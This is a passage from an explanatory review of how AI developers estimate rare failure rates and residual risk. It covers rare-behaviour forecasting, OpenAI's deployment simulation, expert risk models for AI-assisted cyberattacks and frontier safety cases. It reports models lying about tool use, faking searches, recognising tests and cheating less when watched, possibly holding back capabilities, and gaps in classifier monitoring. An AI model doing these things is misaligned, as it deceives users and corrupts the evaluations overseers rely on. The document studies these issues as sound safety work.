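A reproduced failure is also evidence that the model can produce the harmful output at all. If the testing procedure would falsely report a harmful output 1% of the time, a reproduced one multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. Finding no failures barely changes those odds, because a capable model may not have received the right prompt. For weapon instructions, capability may matter more than the average failure rate, because an attacker needs only one working prompt.

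Skilled red-teamers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Kaur imagines an expert campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Matching this with a fixed list would take about 4,400 clean prompts at an elevated rate of 0.1%. But a high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a failed campaign informative. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by less than a factor of eight.

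These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure them, the developer would have to run the same campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes the result of such a check. A campaign of a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, also counts as only one trial.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Counting harmful replies discards some information. A model that refuses a request a hundred times may still comply once in 10,000 tries, and a query like that is more worrying than one that would never work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. This is r(x) for a single kind of failure. If n queries have elicitation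 probabilities e₁ to eₙ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues forecast the results of a larger number of queries using only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They converted each probability e to a score, −ln(−ln e), and plotted it against the logarithm of the query's rarity. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value represents a 1-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest a 1-in-100 query. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, these points should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the points and extended it to rarer queries.

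On such a line, ln e shrinks by the same factor each time rarity increases tenfold. In the following made-up example, the exponent halves each time.

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

A test of one reply to each of 1,000 queries would very probably find no failures. But the worst of 100,000 queries would cause a failure in about one in ten replies.

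Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. Sampling enough replies to every query would have taken too much computation, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of using the ten highest.

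| Quantity forecast | Average error, in powers of ten | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The method did better with more data. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. It underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

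In a more realistic but smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the instructions. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Part of the improvement probably comes from the narrower range of probabilities, since 100 to 500 replies per query are too few to measure a probability far below 1 in 500. They also forecast how often models with different standing instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline, though a model may act differently in an open-ended task.

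All these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't learn from the model's replies and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. If attackers find a new technique after release, the line fitted to the old queries no longer applies.

The experiments also extrapolated across at most three powers of ten, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests covers six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but as with Butler and Finelli's extrapolation from repaired bugs, nobody can check it at that scale without the large test it was meant to replace. The method could also miss a failure that depends on a specific trigger. If a model misbehaves only when a request includes a certain phrase, and no test query includes it, the ten highest probabilities contain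 no information about that failure.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that has already deployed a model can test a new one on real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of past conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real traffic and compares the rates of misbehaviour with those from the test.

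The study covered four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The researchers analysed three of the releases retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They replaced these forecasts on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic, but they did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

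The table gives six of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
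| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had run the audit then.

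The simulation's forecasts were better than those from OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among 13 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the usual test for 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did not significantly outperform assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Its forecasts were closer for only 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues point out that they were closer for 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. That comparison is more useful for finding problems, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

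To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own deployment. Even on these conversations, the simulation sometimes gave the wrong rates, because it did not reproduce the conditions in which the released model worked. If it had reproduced them perfectly, the largest error would have been only about a factor of 2.5.

Tools make such a reproduction difficult. An agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, may use tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, search the web and change a database. The original files and web pages may no longer exist, and giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses.

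It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A GPT-5.4 judge saw a real session paired with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A better judge might still find differences.

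OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. The sample leaves out business customers, API use, and conversations with attached files, so the rates do not cover all use.

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so its researchers repeated the forecasting with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had newer models write replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a related analysis of five models, in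 which 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

One failure in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.001%, but a failure has to occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample that size. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories closest to agents' work, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which an agent could fail. The replication also came from OpenAI's own staff, who had the private data needed to check it.

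### When the model recognises the test

A test is representative only if the system treats a test input as it would treat the same input in use. Unlike a valve, a language model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The clues may be in the wording of the task, such as an exam-style question or an implausibly convenient chance to cheat. If such clues change the model's behaviour, the test measures how it behaves when they are present, but most real inputs do not contain them.

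Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those simulated by replaying real conversations and 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that a conversation is a test, at least for ordinary chats.

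Evaluation awareness may also become harder to detect. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests of models, several properties that help people monitor them are weakening.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

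Experiments at OpenAI suggest that the effect can be in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in the real tasks. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Giving the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from giving an incorrect one.

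A small experiment on another Anthropic model found a change in the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. The result also fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

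A confidence bound can be wrong even if an agent recognises only some tests. Suppose an agent fails dangerously in one of every 1,000 tasks where it does not suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects 95% of test tasks, only 500 tasks in a test of 10,000 can reveal the failures, so the agent has a 61% chance of showing none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, less than a third of the true rate. If the agent recognised every test task, a longer test would only push the bound further below the true rate. Testing before approval also cannot bound the failure rate of a system that behaves differently afterwards.

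### How rare and how severe

The methods differ in the rates they can reach and the harms they can measure.

| Method | Rarest failures covered so far | Harms measured |
|---|---|---|
| Published sets of 250 to 2,100 prompts | Upper bounds of 1.2% to 0.14% with no failures | Mostly harmful replies to direct requests |
| 100,000 clean, independent prompts | Upper bound of 0.003% | Whatever the prompts request and the grader recognises |
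| Elicitation-probability forecasts | The worst of about 90,000 queries | Dangerous instructions and multiple-choice answers |
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | About one in 200,000 messages | Known kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary chats |
| Simulation with WildChat | About one in 100,000 replies | The same, but weak for agents |

These methods suit failures that are common enough to count and mild enough for users to encounter while the developer improves the model. Most of the harms in OpenAI's study are of this kind, such as a false claim to have finished a task. A service with a billion messages a day would still have 5,000 failures daily at a rate of one failure in 200,000 messages.

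The limit for catastrophic failures would have to be far stricter. At a billion requests a day, expecting no more than one catastrophe in ten years requires a rate of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ per request, roughly 18 million times lower than OpenAI's simulation can measure. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone would take about 11 trillion requests, or 30 years of the service's traffic.

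## Risk models built from scenarios and expert judgement

No developer can wait 30 years for enough requests to rule out a catastrophe, and some of the harms people fear from AI have never happened. Engineers estimate the risk of such events with probabilistic risk assessment. They split an accident into steps, give each step a probability or frequency, and combine these with the size of the harm. The steps are more common than the accident, so analysts may have records of some of them, and they ask experts to estimate the rest.

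The method comes mainly from nuclear power and aerospace. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of its two main tools, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the accident and traces back the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and the containment building then leaks one time in ten, the plant would release radiation by this path once in a million years.

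The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Commission announced that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But the Lewis group thought the method was sound and recommended that the Commission use it more widely.

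### Six steps from a benchmark to a risk estimate

SaferAI, a research organisation, has adapted the approach to AI misuse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe six steps that they developed with cyberattacks as their example.

The first step is to choose scenarios that each combine an attacker, a target and a type of attack, such as a criminal gang that uses ransomware against small companies. The lists of attackers, targets and attack types give 560 combinations, so the modellers keep only a few, favouring those that are plausible, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI.

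They then break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They divide the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network and spreading through it. Narrow stages are easier to match with data, but they may leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the attack as a whole.

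The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI. Analysts base the estimate on past incidents and ask a specialist to review it. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read carefully, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

The fourth step is to find evidence of what an AI system can do. For each factor, the analysts choose a relevant benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and rank its tasks by difficulty. One benchmark is Cybench, a set of 40 computer security puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each.

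Experts then estimate how much AI of a given ability would help. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to develop a piece of malware if a certain task were the hardest its AI could reliably do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. This procedure is called a Delphi study.

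Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers by repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of expected yearly damage. Using one expert per run preserves any general optimism or pessimism in the expert's answers, which would partly cancel out if a run mixed experts.

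### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe ransomware attacks on small companies.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Chance of then locking the files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
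| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $48.6 million | 4.86 |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but the expected damage rises almost fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way, so if every input were 30% below its true value, the true total would be 8.5 times the estimate.

A wide range can matter more than the best guess. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with a lower limit a, a most likely value m, an upper limit b, and a mean of

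(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks the damage per attack with AI is most likely $120,000 but could range from $50,000 to $1 million. The mean is then $255,000, and using it instead of the most likely value raises the expected yearly damage from $48.6 million to $103 million. Such estimates express uncertainty about the average attack, not how much worse than average a single attack could be, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

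### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Because a single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert and then a second round, the experts estimated the effect of AI only for ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers.

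The best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason for the decreases was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Another was an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its mean even if the best guess stays the same.

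The results also became outdated quickly. The best AI in the study solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excluded the benchmark because it could no longer distinguish between leading systems. The cyber study had also estimated significantly higher risks for a modelled AI that could do every task on its benchmarks.

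Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. If two quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 11 times lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were indeed much larger, sometimes more than ten times as large.

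The close match on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups saw the same baseline figures before they answered. The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the humans did, but one language model played all five, so they are not independent sources. They sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though their instructions stated that it could also do all the easier tasks.

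### Are the experts any good at this?

Two groups can agree and both be wrong, so their forecasts should be judged by calibration, meaning that events given a 10% chance should happen about 10% of the time. Calibration is very hard to check for rare events. By the rule of three, showing that events rated at 1 in 1,000 really are that rare would take about 3,000 such forecasts, none of which came true. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes.

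The cyber study used a weaker check, based on the idea that experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are far from the group's average. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

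*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Catastrophic harm meant something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they were not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

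The size of the panel doesn't make these figures well calibrated. Averaging many answers cancels out individual errors, but not a bias that most of the panel shares. People who choose to study AI risk, for example, may have been more worried about it than others from the start.

### Safeguards that fail together

Analysts also have to decide how to combine the probabilities. Suppose a developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests and adds a filter that checks its replies, and the model and the filter each miss one harmful request in 1,000. Both will miss one in a million if they fail independently, but one in 1,000 if they fail on exactly the same requests.

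When the dependence is unknown, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, recommends bounds that hold in every case. If the safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

If two safeguards have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 0.1. It would be 0.02 if the failures were independent. With more safeguards, the upper bound is still the lowest individual failure probability.

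| Safeguards | Each fails | All fail, if independent | All fail, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |

A developer with no evidence about dependence can therefore claim no credit for a second safeguard unless it is better than the first.

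The true figure usually lies between those in the two columns. Some inputs are hard for every safeguard, just as some are hard for every program when separate teams write them. If one harmful request in 2,000 uses a disguise that defeats both the training and the filter, the two will fail together at least 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

To do better than the worst case, testers can measure how often the filter fails on requests that got past the model's training. If it stops 299 of them in a row, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1%. The chance that both the training and the filter fail is then at most 1 in 100,000. With random requests this saves no work, because the testers would need about 299,000 to find 299 that the model failed to refuse, roughly as many as they would need to test the whole system directly. Red-teamers can find such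 requests much faster, but these may differ from the ones that real attackers use.

The stages of an attack raise the same problem. Murray and colleagues avoid assuming that the stages are independent by asking experts for the chance that each stage succeeds given that the previous one did. This works only if the experts take the earlier success into account. Suppose an attack has ten stages. Half of the attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, and the other half pass 10% of the time. An expert who thinks of the average attacker would give every stage a 50% chance, which implies that about one attack in 1,000 succeeds. The true figure is 17%, almost 180 times higher, because nearly everyone who passes the first few stages is skilled.

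The number of possible links between factors grows quickly as factors are added. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, and that most current risk models assume the factors are independent, which is rarely justified. The SaferAI model, for example, doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

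### When the real path is missing

A risk model can also leave out the path that the harm eventually takes. Some models include a "leak" term to allow for unlisted causes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not included every path. If a model puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000,000, but an unlisted path has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, the true risk is about 100 times the estimate. Better estimates of the listed steps will not reveal this.

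Even when a risk model includes a step, it can omit some of the ways to complete it. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a biological attack, in which the attacker may have several ways to obtain a pathogen and several ways to spread it. Counting only one route per stage understates the chance of success. If each stage has three independent routes, each with a 1% chance of success, the attacker has about a 3% chance at each stage. The chance of passing both stages is then almost nine times what a model with one route per stage would give. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological misuse was too thin to support a numerical limit.

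SaferAI's choice of scenarios favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is reasonable for ordinary losses, but a catastrophe is more likely to involve a new kind of attack. The method also has trouble with attacks that nobody has yet attempted, because it multiplies a baseline frequency of zero by the effect of AI and gets zero however large that effect is.

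The risk estimates for every scenario will be too low if an AI system can do better than its benchmark scores show, either because testers didn't bring out its full ability or because it deliberately held back. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this error to outweigh every other uncertainty once a risk model includes it.

### What unreliable numbers are good for

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their cyber study, but still think they are worth publishing. A critic can dispute a specific number, such as a 30% chance of getting into a network, more easily than a statement that the risk is "significant". Events can also prove a number wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, its makers know they have to revise it. One of the SaferAI models predicts a rise in a certain kind of ransomware attack that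 should be large enough for security companies to notice.

They also argue, as Ashmore does for software, that estimates can rank safeguards even when the total is unreliable. In the worked example, a safeguard that halves the chance of getting into the network also halves the expected damage, whether there are 150 criminal groups or 15,000. If both cost the same, it is better than a safeguard that reduces the damage per attack by 20%. But this ranking can be wrong if the list of paths is incomplete. Suppose an unlisted route into the network causes nine times as much expected damage as the listed one. The first safeguard then removes only 5% of the total, while the second still removes 20% because it works however the attackers got in.

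A rough total may also be enough if it is far from the limit. Anterola and colleagues estimated the yearly damage from giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. They started from worldwide cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and ignored any help that AI gives to defenders. The result was $67.9 billion of additional damage a year. Starting from $100 billion instead would give $13.6 billion, still far above their reference point of $1 billion. For access restricted to vetted customers, the estimate was much closer to $1 billion, and they made no strong claim about that case.

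This kind of argument works better for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is low enough. Leaving out a path to harm lowers the estimate, and so does treating safeguards that share a weakness as independent. A low estimate may therefore be the result of these mistakes, while correcting them would only raise a high one. Srivastava proposes that developers record residual risk either as an upper bound or as an explicit statement that they cannot estimate it, and never treat a missing estimate as zero.

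## Safety cases and risk reports for frontier models

Developers of frontier AI rarely publish a numerical upper bound on residual risk. The closest they offer is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry has formally used safety cases since 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted them. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI has grown since 2024.

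### Three grounds for a low-risk claim

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that most of these safety cases rely on arguments from inability, control or alignment. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try.

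If the danger comes from the model's own actions, a catastrophe happens only if all three protections fail:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and trying)

The "if" in the last two terms matters because a model that can carry out a long attack on a computer network is probably also better at hiding its intentions and finding gaps in monitoring. Tests on weaker models may therefore underestimate both terms.

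In misuse, a person tries to cause harm with the model's help. The developer then has to argue that the model can't help much, or that its refusals and filters would stop it from helping.

### What Anthropic argues

Anthropic published a *Risk Report* in February 2026 and another in August. The sabotage section of the February report starts with prior expectations, based on earlier models and on the behaviour that training rewards, and then adds a pre-deployment assessment of the model. A Bayesian argument follows the same order, but Anthropic gave its conclusion in words rather than as a probability. In its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

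The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it affects the model's behaviour generally and "context-dependent" if it appears only in some situations.

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Ground |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
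| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Alignment |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Alignment |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Alignment |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control |
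| The list of threats is sufficient | All three |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Misuse |

Anthropic gives four reasons for the third claim. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify "very unlikely" if they are at least partly independent. One of them is the alignment assessment, whose value depends on how often it would expose a severely misaligned model. Suppose the other three reasons leave a 10% chance of severe misalignment, and the assessment would expose 80% of severely misaligned models. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if such models recognise the tests and the assessment exposes only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 8%. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

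Verbal ratings also make it hard to see which argument reduces the risk most. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that the model would try to cause a catastrophe, and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards would stop it 60% of the time. These figures are illustrative, not Anthropic's. The overall risk then depends on the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe.

| Chance that the model is able | Chance that it tries | Chance that safeguards fail | Chance of catastrophe |
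|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 40% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 40% | 1 in 500 |
| 100% | 5% | 40% | 1 in 50 |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | About 1 in 6 |

In the first row, inability reduces the risk 200-fold, while alignment and control together reduce it 50-fold. The last row allows for a more capable model being better at deception and evasion.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August claims about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods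 would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR had already accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting the argument for it. In a February report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small survey about use of the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that was not available until after Anthropic had released the model, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

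The evidence for control has also had gaps. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also discusses a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Even a small gap can account for most of the risk. If a filter misses one in 1,000 of the dangerous requests it screens, but 1% of dangerous requests never pass through it, the whole system misses about 11 in 1,000, and further tests of the filter would not reveal this.

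A company may also learn of a failure long after it has rated the risk. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic identified it only in August, because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. A wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and this search found all four known incidents again. If those four are a random sample of such incidents, this result shows with 95% confidence only that the wider search finds at least 47% of them.

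### Why the inability argument weakens

Inability is the easiest of the three grounds to test while models are weak. If a model can't complete a task much easier than the feared attack, it almost certainly can't complete the attack. But this works only if testers have tasks that the model fails, because results from a model that completes every task establish only a minimum level of ability.

METR encountered this problem with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR (2026) could not use these tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models and Anthropic had shared some supporting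 evidence. That judgement is reasonable, but a trend is weaker evidence of a model's limits than failure on a task would be.

The margin also disappears quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software task a model can complete in half of attempts doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long the task would take a skilled person. If a catastrophe required tasks 16 times as long as the model can manage today, the margin would last about 14 months at that pace. It would be shorter for an attacker who could try many times and needed to succeed only once.

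A developer may also be unsure whether its models have already crossed its own warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of causing harm, alignment and control must provide all of the risk reduction. Meeting a risk limit of 1 in 10,000 could then mean a 1% chance that the model tries to cause harm and a 1% chance that safeguards fail if it does. The evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed falls far short of supporting such figures.

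### Capability thresholds and acceptable risk

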